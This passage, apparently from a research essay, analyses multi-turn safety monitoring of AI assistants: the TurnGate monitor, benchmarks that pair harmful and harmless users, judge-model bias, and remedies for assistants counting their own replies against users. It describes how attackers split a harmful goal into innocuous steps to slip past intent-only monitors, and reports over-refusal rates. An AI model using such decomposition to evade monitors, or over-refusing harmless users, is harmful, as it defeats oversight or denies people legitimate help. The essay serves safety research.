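| All the user's messages | A question about locks, then "go on" | It can't tell how much the assistant has revealed |
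| The whole conversation and the drafted reply | Everything above | It may attribute the assistant's words to the tenant |

A classifier that reads only the user's messages can't mistake the assistant's words for evidence of what the user wants. This helps it judge intent, although it lacks the context it needs to understand a user's short answers. Leaving out the assistant's replies is a serious weakness when the classifier has to judge danger. Shen and colleagues point out that the same series of questions can be safe if the assistant answers in general terms and harmful if it supplies working details. A classifier that reads only the questions has to block both conversations or allow both.

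### The turn that completes the harm

Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate to detect users who spread a harmful aim over many innocent-looking questions. After the assistant drafts a reply, TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the user's latest message and the draft, then passes or blocks the draft. In their tests, a block replaces the draft with a refusal and ends the conversation.

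The monitor tries to find the first turn at which delivering the draft would give the user enough information to cause harm:

t* = min { t : Suff(x(t), g) = 1 }

Here x(t) is everything TurnGate reads at turn t, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if the information in x(t) is enough for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 if it isn't. t* is the earliest turn at which Suff equals 1, which the researchers call the closure turn. If there is no such turn, t* is infinite and the monitor should never block.

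Timing matters because an early block turns away someone who may only be curious, and a late one comes after the user already has the information. The scoring rule therefore rewards TurnGate for blocking exactly at the closure turn and for leaving a harmless conversation alone, and penalizes it for blocking a harmless conversation or missing a closure turn. It also penalizes an early block in a harmful conversation, but Shen and colleagues tried versions in which this penalty shrinks as the block gets closer to the closure turn. If the closure turn is the eighth and TurnGate blocks at the sixth, the penalty is a quarter of the maximum in one version, about 44% in another, and the full amount in the strictest.

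To train it, the researchers needed conversations with a known closure turn. An automated questioner pursued 400 harmful and 400 harmless aims in chemistry and cybersecurity, 20 times each, producing 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones with similar technical vocabulary. An automatic judge marked the turn at which each harmful conversation had revealed enough. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first on these labels and then by rewarding well-timed decisions.

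Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detected harmful conversations substantially better than existing monitors while keeping over-refusal low. It also blocked fewer harmless conversations than monitors that couldn't see the replies. The advantage held for other subjects, automated attackers and assistants. This is good evidence that the replies contain information that a safety monitor needs.

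A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still block many harmless conversations if harmful ones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and blocks 2% of harmless ones. On a test set with 8,000 of each, it would make 7,200 correct blocks and 160 wrong ones. If only one real conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 90 correct blocks and about 20,000 wrong ones. The real number of wrong blocks should be lower, because most people never discuss anything resembling the test conversations, and a company could run the monitor only on sensitive subjects. Long conversations, however, make false alarms more likely. A monitor with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each turn would wrongly block almost one in ten 20-turn conversations, if the errors were independent.

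The definition of a false alarm is also a problem. The researchers set t* to infinity for the harmless conversations because the questioner had a harmless aim. But a curious student and a would-be attacker can have the same conversation, word for word, and receive the same dangerous information. TurnGate could only make the same decision in both cases. Under the researchers' labels, a block would be correct for the attacker and a false alarm for the student.

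### Two judgments from one conversation

It helps to separate two quantities that an assistant or a monitor may have to estimate:

expected harm from a reply = P(user means harm) × extra harm the reply makes possible

This is a simplification, since people can also cause harm by accident. The first factor is about the user, and the assistant's earlier replies should count only as context for what the user wrote. The second factor is about the information the user now has, and the earlier replies count in full because the user can act on them no matter who raised the subject.

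Suppose a dangerous project needs five pieces of information. An assistant volunteers the first four, one at a time, and the user writes "go on" after each. If 1% of such users mean harm at the start, and they are 1.1 times as likely as others to write "go on", the probability of harmful intent after the fourth "go on" is only about 1.5%. The assistant has now drafted the fifth piece.

A monitor that ignored the earlier replies would see only one harmless-looking fact and pass it. If it instead treated each reply as evidence of intent, with the same false factor of four as in the lock example, it would put the probability of harmful intent at 79% and treat the user as an attacker. The right judgment is that the user is probably harmless but the fifth piece would complete something dangerous. If the project could kill many people, the assistant should withhold that piece even when the probability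 of harmful intent is only 1.5%. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks at far lower probabilities. If the project is opening an ordinary door lock, the assistant can probably provide the piece.

Assessing a user's intent separately from the accumulated harm of the assistant's replies also helps against people who do mean harm. Someone could let the assistant volunteer everything and never type a suspicious word. Their messages would contain almost no evidence of intent, and a check on intent that discounted the assistant's replies would be easier to fool. A check on accumulated harm would still work because it includes what the assistant has already provided. So an assistant can give users the benefit of the doubt about their purpose without giving them a dangerous set of instructions piece by piece.

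The two judgments should also last different lengths of time. If the user drops the project and asks for help with a cover letter, the assistant has no reason to be guarded. But if the user comes back to the project an hour later, the first four pieces still count, because the user still has them.

Shen and colleagues call their task "malicious-intent detection", although they write that they want to do more than infer intent, and their closure turn depends on what the assistant reveals. The name could be misleading if a company stored TurnGate's blocks as a record of the user. In the example above, an assistant offered four-fifths of a dangerous project to someone who kept typing "go on", but the record would show a user with malicious intent, and a later model might treat that as fact.

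## Testing safety judgments that depend on the whole conversation

A company needs more than an overall refusal rate to tell whether its assistant treats its own earlier replies as evidence against users. It has to compare conversations that differ in who raised the sensitive subject, and know which users meant harm.

### Four kinds of conversation

The simplest design has two kinds of user, harmless and harmful, and two kinds of conversation, one where the user raises the sensitive matter and one where the assistant does. Researchers count how often the assistant flags the user, meaning that it refuses or otherwise treats them as someone who probably means harm. These results are invented:

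| | User raised the matter | Assistant raised the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users flagged | 20% | 40% |
| Harmful users flagged | 80% | 92% |

Suppose harmless users raised the matter themselves in 90% of their test conversations. The test then gives a wrongful flag rate of 22% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%). With an even mix, the same assistant's rate is 30%. If its developer later cuts the 40% rate to 30%, the result falls from 22% to 21% on the first test but from 30% to 25% on the even mix. A developer who saw only the first test might think the fix had hardly worked.

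The measure of misattribution is the gap between the two rates for harmless users:

gap = P(flag | harmless user, assistant raised it) − P(flag | harmless user, user raised it)

The gap here is 20 points whatever the mix of conversations, but a lopsided test set gives an imprecise estimate of it. If the assistant raised the matter in only 20 of 200 harmless conversations, the margin of error on the gap would be about 22 points either way. An even split would reduce that to about 12.

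In the lock example, accepting an offer was much weaker evidence of a planned burglary than asking unprompted. An assistant that weighed this evidence correctly would flag fewer harmless users when it had raised the matter itself, so its gap would be negative. A positive gap is a clear sign of trouble, but some misattribution can still occur when the gap is zero.

An assistant could also show a positive gap just because it continues the guarded tone of its own remark. Researchers can check for this by also asking the assistant how likely the user is to mean harm.

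### Why the test needs harmful users

An assistant that never flags anyone has a gap of zero and is useless as a safeguard. The second row of the table also shows what kind of error the assistant is making. Signal detection theory measures how well a judge tells two groups apart:

d′ = z(harmful users flagged) − z(harmless users flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. In the invented results, d′ is about 1.7 in both columns, so the assistant tells harmful users from harmless ones equally well, but it is more suspicious of everyone after raising the matter itself. If it had flagged only 80% of harmful users in the second column, d′ would have fallen to 1.1, and its remark would have made it worse at telling the two groups apart as well as more suspicious. Developers' standing instructions mostly change how suspicious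 the assistant is, with less effect on how well it tells harmful from harmless, according to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026).

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores assistants on paired harmful and harmless conversations, each with three user messages, built around 752 photographs. In one pair, about people near a cliff edge, the user first asks either where it would be easiest to push someone off or what safety precautions to take. The next two questions are nearly the same in both versions. In another type of pair, the first two messages are identical and only the last one reveals the user's purpose.

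The models picked the user's purpose from four descriptions. On the pairs where the last message reveals that purpose, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 77% overall. That score doesn't show that the models have opposite weaknesses. GPT-4.1 was correct for 90% of harmless users and 63% of harmful ones, while Sonnet 4.5 was correct for 74% of harmless users and 80% of harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues also had a judge model rate replies from 1 to 5, for safety with harmful users and for helpfulness with harmless ones. On the pairs where the user reveals the purpose in the first message, GPT-5.2 scored 4.50 for safety and 4.15 for helpfulness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.00 and 2.75. GPT-5.2 did better on both, so Opus 4.5 wasn't less helpful simply because it was safer.

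### Changing one thing at a time

A fair measurement of the gap requires the conversations in the two columns to differ only in who raised the matter. The facts, total length and last message must be the same. In one version, the tenant asks how door locks work and mentions having heard that some open without a key. In the other, the tenant asks only how locks work, and the assistant adds that some open without a key. In both, the tenant then writes "How does that work?"

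The information has to match so that the answer is equally dangerous in both versions, because that danger alone can justify withholding it from anyone. The harmful users' conversations also have to contain something that harmless people would seldom type. If the conversations match word for word, as TurnGate's training labels allowed, no assistant can tell the users apart.

In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) show how well a matched pair can work. Their benchmark covers everyday tasks that become dangerous because of something earlier in the conversation, such as cutting tomatoes on a board that has held raw chicken. For 60 of the cases, they edited one earlier user message so that the danger was either present or absent, and kept the assistant's earlier replies, the pictures and the final request the same. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance and the user's vehicle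 is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall.

Four current models advised going ahead in 3% to 17% of trials when the danger was present and in 71% to 85% when it was absent. Since only the user's words changed, the assistant's earlier replies can't explain the difference.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, did the reverse, keeping the user's messages and changing the assistant's. In tasks where the user gives an instruction piece by piece, they replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The final answers' scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations.

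Two of their controls belong in any safety test of this kind. One was for length, because the placeholder shortened the history as well as removing its content. For a smaller set, they repeated the placeholder word until it matched the length of each original reply. The improvement was 0.068 with the long placeholder and 0.069 with the short one, so length made almost no difference.

The other control is for chance. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time, making about six attempts per conversation. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But some bad conversations would go better when rerun even without edits, and six attempts make a lucky improvement more likely. The researchers therefore reran a subset without edits, and the edited versions still did better. A safety test that selects unfair refusals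 and then shows that an edit fixes them needs the same control.

### Borrowed replies

To test every model on the same conversation, researchers usually have to write the assistant's earlier turns themselves or take them from another model. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) takes all of them from an older version of GPT-4. The benchmark puts up to seven related exchanges before an ordinary request, then compares the model's answer with an answer to the same request without those exchanges.

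This makes the scores comparable, because no model gets an easier conversation by having written better replies earlier. One setting compares each model's answers in conversation with its own single-message answers, which separates its skill at conversation from its general ability. A win rate below 50% means the conversation made the model's answers worse. GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% of these comparisons, and only one of the ten models, Qwen 3 8B, won more than half.

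However, GPT-5 Chat was continuing from an older model's replies, and its own replies might have affected it differently. Graf and colleagues tested part of this concern by having the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write the earlier turns instead. Scores changed by at most two points and the ranking stayed almost the same, though the top two models swapped places on one measure. This suggests that the quality of the borrowed replies made little difference. But all six models in that test were versions of one small model, Olmo 3 7B, and neither version of the test used a model's own replies.

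The result may not carry over to safety judgments either. Each of the benchmark's requests makes sense by itself, so a model can ignore the history and still answer well. A judgment about the tenant depends on the history, and a borrowed remark about burglars may be more or less alarming than the one the tested model would have made. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that operate software, warns that the tested model can also pick up the style of the reference replies, which can inflate its later scores. Similarly, a calm borrowed history could make a normally suspicious assistant calmer and inflate its score. The model is unlikely to object to the borrowed turns, since models seldom notice inserted turns unless asked.

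In their main test, Deng and colleagues fixed only the user's messages and let each model keep its own replies. This is more realistic, but models then differ in how often they raise a sensitive matter, and if a model never raises one, its second column is empty.

Researchers can get matched conversations from a model's own replies by sending it the same opening message many times and sorting the replies by whether they mention keyless opening. Because the tenant's message never changes, chance decides which replies include the remark. Researchers can then continue the conversation from both kinds of reply and compare the flags. They would still have to check that the two kinds match in length and tone. It would also make sense to run the borrowed version alongside, because the difference between the two results would show how much the borrowing matters.

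### Judges who read the same replies

Many benchmarks use a second model to judge whether each refusal was justified. If that judge reads the whole transcript, it sees the assistant's remark about burglars and can make the same mistake as the assistant. Suppose it counts half of the wrongful flags in the second column as justified because those users look suspicious to it too. The reported rate then falls from 40% to 20%, the same as in the first column, and the results no longer show the gap.

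Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judge models on seven benchmarks, changing only the information they gave the judges. That information mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Paying for a better judge is therefore unlikely to make up for poorly chosen evidence.

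Telling the judge to be careful may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines judges that see an earlier score before giving their own. In the one case where it tested remedies, neither written reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the earlier score's influence. The judge's explanations may not reveal bias either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured text labelled as an expert's or a human's over text labelled as a language model's, but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons.

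The judge's instructions can also bias it before it reads the conversation. One prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes the conversations to the judge as "adversarial red-team conversations", in which testers deliberately try to provoke unsafe replies. That description is accurate there, but in a test where half the users are harmless, it would encourage the judge to treat harmless digressions about locks as attacks.

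Judges can also give context too little weight. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change a verdict when the context departed from what they already considered safe. Such a judge would disregard the assistant's remark, but also the tenant's explanation of being locked out.

The two-by-two design avoids most of this trouble because the researchers already know which users are harmless. The judge only has to label what the reply did, such as answering, refusing or asking a question, and it can usually do that without the history. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, for example, the model that settles disagreements between judges receives the reply and the judges' labels but not the original prompt, and its instructions limit it to visible behaviour.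 Huang and colleagues partly followed this approach by showing their judge only the user's messages.

Blinding does harm when the judge needs the hidden material. When Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the requirements, the answers got worse. A judge also needs to know what "that" refers to in "How does that work?" to decide whether the reply was helpful.

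Researchers usually check a judge against people. Deng and colleagues found that their judge matched human safety verdicts for 269 of 300 conversations. If most of the 31 disagreements fell in one of the four kinds of conversation, they could create or hide a gap, so researchers have to measure agreement separately for each kind. Liu and colleagues compared average safety scores on a sample of 50 conversations. For GPT-4.1, the judge's average was 2.77 and the human average was 2.81. But averages can match even when the judge is too harsh on some conversations and too lenient on others. The human raters may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from the remark about burglars.

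### Scores that come from length

A classifier can separate harmful from harmless conversations very well without learning anything about intent, if the two sets differ in some superficial way. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, demonstrates this most clearly. Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 conversations in which one model tried to lead another, step by step, into giving harmful help. They turned each one into a path through a mathematical space that represents meaning, then trained classifiers to tell from the path's shape whether the attempt had succeeded.

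The classifiers scored 0.991 on AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers did this mostly by telling short conversations from long ones, because the attacker stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 exchanges on average, while every failed attempt ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of exchanges from their input made no difference, because the length of the path still revealed it.

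When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six exchanges of conversations that lasted at least that long, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They converted the scores to d′, the measure used above, which is 3.35 for the original result and 0.74 for the best of the later ones. If length and shape are independent signals, their squares add up:

3.35² ≈ 3.27² + 0.74²

Length then accounts for 3.27² out of 3.35², or about 95%. The exact share depends on assuming that both signals follow bell curves, but the fall in AUROC doesn't.

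Some signal remained even after two exchanges, with an AUROC of 0.61. The paper presents this as an early sign of "adversarial intent", which goes further than the data allow because every conversation came from an attacker. The classifiers predicted whether an attack would work and never had to distinguish harmful users from harmless ones. Their input also included the assistant's replies, and the researchers interpret one of the surviving features as the assistant gradually giving in. If a company used such a score to judge users, the score would partly reflect how easily its own model gives in.

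In the two-by-two design, conversations where the assistant raises the matter will tend to have longer replies and shorter user messages. Before trusting a classifier's score, researchers can train a crude classifier on message lengths alone. If the crude classifier does nearly as well, the test set is faulty. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal message lengths, which takes little extra work.

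Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*. Their data contain 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations of similar length. They also made difficult harmless examples by rewriting the risky messages as discussions of safety, so that sensitive vocabulary alone wouldn't reveal which conversations were harmful.

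### Users with an assigned purpose

In CarryOnBench, Zheng and colleagues gave the model playing the user a "true benign scenario" to follow. Assigning a purpose makes it possible to score the test, because the researchers know what the simulated user wants. It also makes every case clearer than many real ones, since a real person asking about locks may have two purposes or no settled purpose at all.

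Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike in style, and showed too little realistic frustration and ambiguity. The excess cooperation matters when a test treats accepting an offer as evidence of intent. In the lock example, would-be burglars accepted one and a half times as often as other tenants. If simulated harmless tenants accept as often as the burglars, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and an assistant will lose marks for treating acceptance as weak evidence of bad intent, even though that is correct with real people.

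Simulated users can also be too reticent. The simulator in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks, and only 1% to 3% of the details it revealed were unprompted. A real tenant might mention being locked out without being asked. A test with reticent users leaves out details that would have cleared them, so it makes wrongful suspicion look more common than it is.

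*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If an assistant is quicker to suspect people who write in those dialects, a simulated test could miss it.

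Fixed scripts avoid the simulator's quirks, but they can't react to what the assistant writes, as real users do. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses 721,000 pairs of neighbouring messages from real chats and finds that hostility was more likely just after the assistant had apologised. The cause may be the mistake that prompted the apology rather than the apology itself. Either way, a script written in advance won't include the angry message, so it can't show whether the assistant holds it against the user.

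Researchers can estimate how often an assistant flags harmless users without assigning or knowing each user's purpose. Suppose 1% of the people who ask about locks mean harm, and an assistant flags 22% of everyone who asks. It must then flag between 21.2% and 22.2% of the harmless people, no matter which users it flagged. A large sample of ordinary conversations could therefore fill the first row of the table quite accurately. It can't fill the second row, because people who mean harm are too rare and seldom admit it. That row will probably have to rely on simulated users or paid testers.

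### Labels from someone who knows the ending

A person who labels a finished conversation knows how it turned out. Suppose 1,000 conversations begin with the same question about locks, and ten of them end with a request for help with a burglary. Someone who reads those ten to the end may mark the opening question as an early warning. But the same question also opened 990 harmless conversations, so at that point each conversation had only a 1% chance of ending with such a request.

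Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it, in fields including medical malpractice and legal decisions. The bias doesn't affect every kind of judgment equally. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable after it happened than before.

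Labels can have the same fault even if no person is biased. Lin and colleagues train their system to predict how many turns remain before a conversation becomes unsafe, so the label for each early turn in a harmful conversation depends on what happened later. The training also rewards the system for showing steadily rising risk as the failure approaches, even if the user has written nothing new. The system predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with false alarms in 12.3% of cases.

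Forecasting is a reasonable aim, and a good forecaster would learn that an ordinary question about locks predicts very little. But half of the training conversations are harmful, so an opening equally common in both halves would appear to carry a 50% risk. The label also records when the conversation became unsafe, but not whether the user or the assistant made it so. If the assistant volunteers something dangerous at the fifth turn, the user's first four messages are treated as leading up to the failure.

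MTMCS-Bench has a smaller version of the problem. In the pairs where only the last message differs, the judge's guidelines describe the second message as "suspicious". The harmless user sends the same second message, so its likelihood ratio within the benchmark is one. Liu and colleagues say that a good model should answer it, but a judge told that the message is suspicious may still reward an assistant for being wary of it.

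Deng and colleagues tell their judge to assess each reply using only what the conversation had revealed by then. But the judge receives the whole conversation and a note describing the danger, so it has to ignore the note and any later turns. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites research that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from withholding it. Researchers can easily withhold later turns by cutting off the transcript after each turn and asking for a verdict before showing the next.

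They can also measure how much hindsight affects their labels. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors the same case history with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. Labellers could likewise get the same opening turns about locks, followed by a burglary, a new front door or nothing. Any difference in how they rate the opening would come from the ending.

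### Who raises the matter in existing benchmarks

The table compares six of the tests. None of them varies who raised the sensitive matter.

| Test | What the researchers vary | Who raises the risky matter |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (MTMCS-Bench) | The user's first or last message | The user |
| Zheng and colleagues (CarryOnBench) | How the user follows up | The user |
| Shen and colleagues (TurnGate) | The questioner's aim | The questioner |
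| Deng and colleagues (DailySafe) | One fact in an earlier user message | The user, by describing a task |
| Graf and colleagues (TurnWise) | Whether there is an earlier conversation | Nobody |
| Li and colleagues | The assistant's earlier replies | Nobody |

Studies of companion chatbots also tend to start from the user's message. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) sorts the Replika app's harmful replies by the simulated user's preceding message. About two thirds followed a message that expressed a risky intention. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) uses real conversations to measure how chatbots respond when users introduce harmful content. Neither approach can show what happens to a user when the chatbot introduces the harmful content first.

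Three searches of recent preprints found no benchmark that varies who introduced the sensitive topic, though so few searches could have missed one. The closest experiment is Chen and colleagues' test of standing arrangements, but it measured whether the model assumed it had permission, and it included only harmless users.

Researchers could build the missing benchmark from existing methods. They could match conversations as closely as Deng and colleagues did, rerun unedited versions as Li and colleagues did, and score harmless and harmful users separately, as Liu and colleagues did. The hardest part would be writing pairs in which the user raises the subject in one conversation and the assistant raises it in the other, while the user's next message sounds natural in both. People phrase a question differently when they thought of it themselves, so a test that removes every such difference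 also removes some evidence about what they want.

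## Ways to stop a model from misreading its own replies

If an assistant counts its own remarks against users, its developer can change the model's input, its instructions, its training or how it reaches a judgment. Researchers have tried versions of the first three, mostly on tasks where the mistake leads to a wrong answer rather than an unfair suspicion. How well these remedies would protect the tenant is therefore partly a guess.

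### Leaving out earlier replies

Leaving out every earlier assistant reply prevents the model from misreading them, but it also makes many follow-up messages impossible to answer. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide, at each user message, whether to keep the assistant's replies or replace them with placeholders.

They had GPT-5.2 answer each message both ways and a judge model pick the better answer. The classifier learned to predict when the answer written with the full history would win, and ties counted as a reason to leave the replies out. Its inputs were the round number, the length of the user's and the assistant's text so far, the type of message (a new request or a follow-up, with or without concrete feedback), and numerical summaries of what the message and the history were about. The system then subtracts a charge for length:

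score = P(full history wins) − λ × (length of the assistant's replies so far ÷ average length)

The method keeps the assistant's earlier replies if the score reaches a chosen threshold. λ is the weight the developer gives to saving computation. If λ is 0.1, the replies are twice the average length, and the predicted chance that the full history produces a better response is 60%, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4.

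The classifier is not very accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "keep" verdicts that are right with the share of true "keep" cases it finds, was 0.61 out of 1. Yet the system retained over 99% of the performance of always keeping the replies, using 87% of the tokens. This is possible because the answers with and without the earlier replies are often about equally good, so a wrong choice often matters little. The classifier also worked on three other models without retraining, doing at least as well as the full history on 88% to 93% of messages. However, one of its inputs was the total number of rounds in the conversation, which a live system wouldn't know.

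Omitting the assistant's earlier replies is a safety risk because the model can't see what it has already disclosed. In the example of the dangerous project split into five pieces, the model might supply the fifth without knowing about the other four. The length penalty increases this risk by making omission more likely when the assistant has written the most. Huang and colleagues also told the model to focus only on the user's latest message, which is a reasonable way to save tokens but makes accumulated harm harder to notice.

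Omitting the model's earlier replies also removes its refusals, so a repeated request is treated as new. This helps harmless users, but it also helps people who mean harm and keep asking.

### Reminding the model

A cheaper approach leaves the history alone and adds an instruction. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested whether reminders keep a model close to its original goal. They measured drift by comparing the model's next-word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation:

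D(t) = Σ q log(q / p)

Here q is the probability that the tested model gives a word at turn t, p is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives it, and Σ sums over all possible words. This quantity, called the KL divergence, is 0 if both models give every word the same probability. If the tested model splits its probability evenly between two words while GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51.

In simulated shopping and airline conversations, three open models each played a customer with a goal. Their drift stayed within a fairly narrow range instead of growing with every turn. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average drift by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

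Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, a level to which drift tends to return. To estimate it, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

The paper takes the equilibrium to be −a/b, the value of D at which the change is zero. Reminders lowered the equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger 70B version, although the paper says that reminders consistently lower the estimates.

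The fitted slopes also show less than the paper suggests. Several are close to −1, which is what random scatter around a fixed average would produce, since a lower reading usually follows a high one. These slopes support the claim that drift doesn't accumulate, but they don't show that something pulls the model back. With reminders, the slope for the 8B model was −2.44. Taken literally, that means the swings grow by 44% each turn instead of settling down.

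Drift could stabilize at a bad level. An assistant that becomes suspicious of the tenant at the second turn and stays equally suspicious has stopped drifting, but it is still wrong about the tenant. The accuracy of a reminder also depends on who writes it. Dongre and colleagues knew each simulated customer's goal and could restate it correctly, but an assistant that has misread the tenant would write "the user wants to get past locks" and repeat its mistake with more authority.

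Repeating a reminder may add little to giving it once. In a pilot by Liu and colleagues with nine simulated people and 27 conversations, two judge models scored how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Scores averaged 0.55 points lower when the conversation was regularly brought back to reality than when there was no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The average with a single safety instruction differed from the average with regular reminders by only 0.03 points, and the interval for that difference is consistent with regular reminders having an advantage of at most about 0.2 points.

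The judges didn't see the instructions, but a simple classifier given the chatbot's text correctly identified which of the three versions it was reading 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The judges may have picked up the same cues. Nine invented people are too few to show that a single instruction is enough in general, though it would be sensible to try that first.

Reminding a model to watch for harm can make it much less helpful. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested one such reminder as a baseline for their own defence. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to review the entire conversation before each reply and consider what the user ultimately wanted and whether the exchange was moving gradually towards something harmful. Across seven kinds of simulated attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 44.0%. On two sets of harmless requests about sensitive subjects,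 the share the model fully answered fell from 93.0% to 61.1%.

If one in 100 sensitive requests came from someone who means harm, then by these figures the reminder would stop about 31 harmful users in every 10,000 requests and deny a full answer to about 3,160 harmless ones. It may not have made the model better at telling harmful users from harmless ones. If every failed attack and every incomplete answer counts as the model flagging a user as harmful, its ability to separate the two groups (d′) is about 0.8 without the reminder and 0.4 with it. That comparison is rough, since the attacks allowed several attempts and the harmless requests were single messages.

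The reminder tells the model to consider whether earlier turns have made the current request more dangerous than it looks, but it doesn't tell it to check who wrote them. An assistant following the reminder could therefore treat its own remark about burglars as evidence that the tenant's request is dangerous. Adding "and note who raised the subject" might not help much, because over-refusal rose even though the reminder warned against refusing over sensitive topics alone.

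### Training on the model's own replies

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that aims at the delusion itself. In the game with the prize and the frog, it works like this:

1. The trainer hides the prize and tells the expert where it is, but not the model.
2. The model gives each box a probability of being the expert's choice, then makes its own choice at random according to those probabilities. That choice goes into the history.
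3. The expert reveals which box they would have opened. The model's penalty is −log P(expert's choice), so it depends on the expert's choice and not on the box the model opened. This is the counterfactual error signal.
4. The model predicts what is in the box it opened. The box opens, and the penalty is −log P(actual contents). This is the factual error signal.

Over many games, the model's chosen box holds the prize half the time. A model that assigns a 99% probability to finding the prize receives an average penalty of 2.31 in the fourth step, compared with 0.69 for one that assigns 50%. The model therefore learns through training that its choice is not evidence of where the prize is. The training software treats the choice as fixed when it adjusts the model, which is how the method represents an intervention.

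For a chat assistant, the hidden fact would be the user's purpose. A trainer could give simulated tenants a purpose, as CarryOnBench does, and have an expert who knows it write the ideal reply at each turn. The assistant would write its own reply, and the tenant would respond to the assistant's reply rather than the expert's. The trainer would use the expert's reply to set the assistant's penalty. Since the assistant would write its replies without knowing the purpose, it would learn that they aren't evidence of which kind of tenant it is talking to.

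Recorded conversations can't replace the expert. Suppose a recording shows a locksmith warning a customer about burglars, and the model in training writes something else. The customer's next recorded message answers the locksmith, not the model. The trainer could switch to another recording in which somebody wrote what the model wrote, but that customer may have had a different purpose. More recordings don't help, because the locksmiths still based their words on things the model can't see. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem and said it would need assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

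They add that a model has to learn to treat the same words differently depending on whether it observes or produces them. In a chat, accurate role labels could mark that distinction. One search of recent preprints found no test of the method on a chat assistant, but a single search could easily miss one. Douglas and colleagues ran a related but much smaller experiment with a padlock game, where training on a model's own attempts reduced its delusion.

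Researchers have since trained chat models to recover from bad earlier replies. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used the finding that models do better when they get a whole problem at once. They first trained a model on sample conversations to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. Then they gave two copies the same mathematics problem. The "student" got it piece by piece and wrote its own reply to each piece, while the "teacher" got all the pieces in one message. Training pushed the student's probabilities for each word of the final answer towards the teacher's.

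Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.7% on problems given in pieces before any training and 55.6% after learning to wait. Adding the teacher raised the score to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection and to 71.7% when Llama wrote them itself. This difference suggests that a model learns to handle its own replies best by practising on them. The untrained model scored 71.5% with all the pieces in one message, so the training made up for the loss from splitting the problems. Training did little harm to scores on problems given in one message, except for the smallest of the five models, which lost 7.6 points.

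Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, took a similar approach with rewards. They used GPT-4o to trace the causes of wrong final answers on problems the models could usually solve from a single message, and it attributed 70% to 90% of those answers to earlier replies. Their training rewards a final answer for being correct, and also for having a high probability under the original model when that model is given all the user's information at once. The training covers users who correct a mistake as well as those who add details. They report that it beat standard training and carried over from mathematics to code. Since they trained only on conversations where the history had done harm, a developer would want to check that the model still uses its earlier replies when it should.

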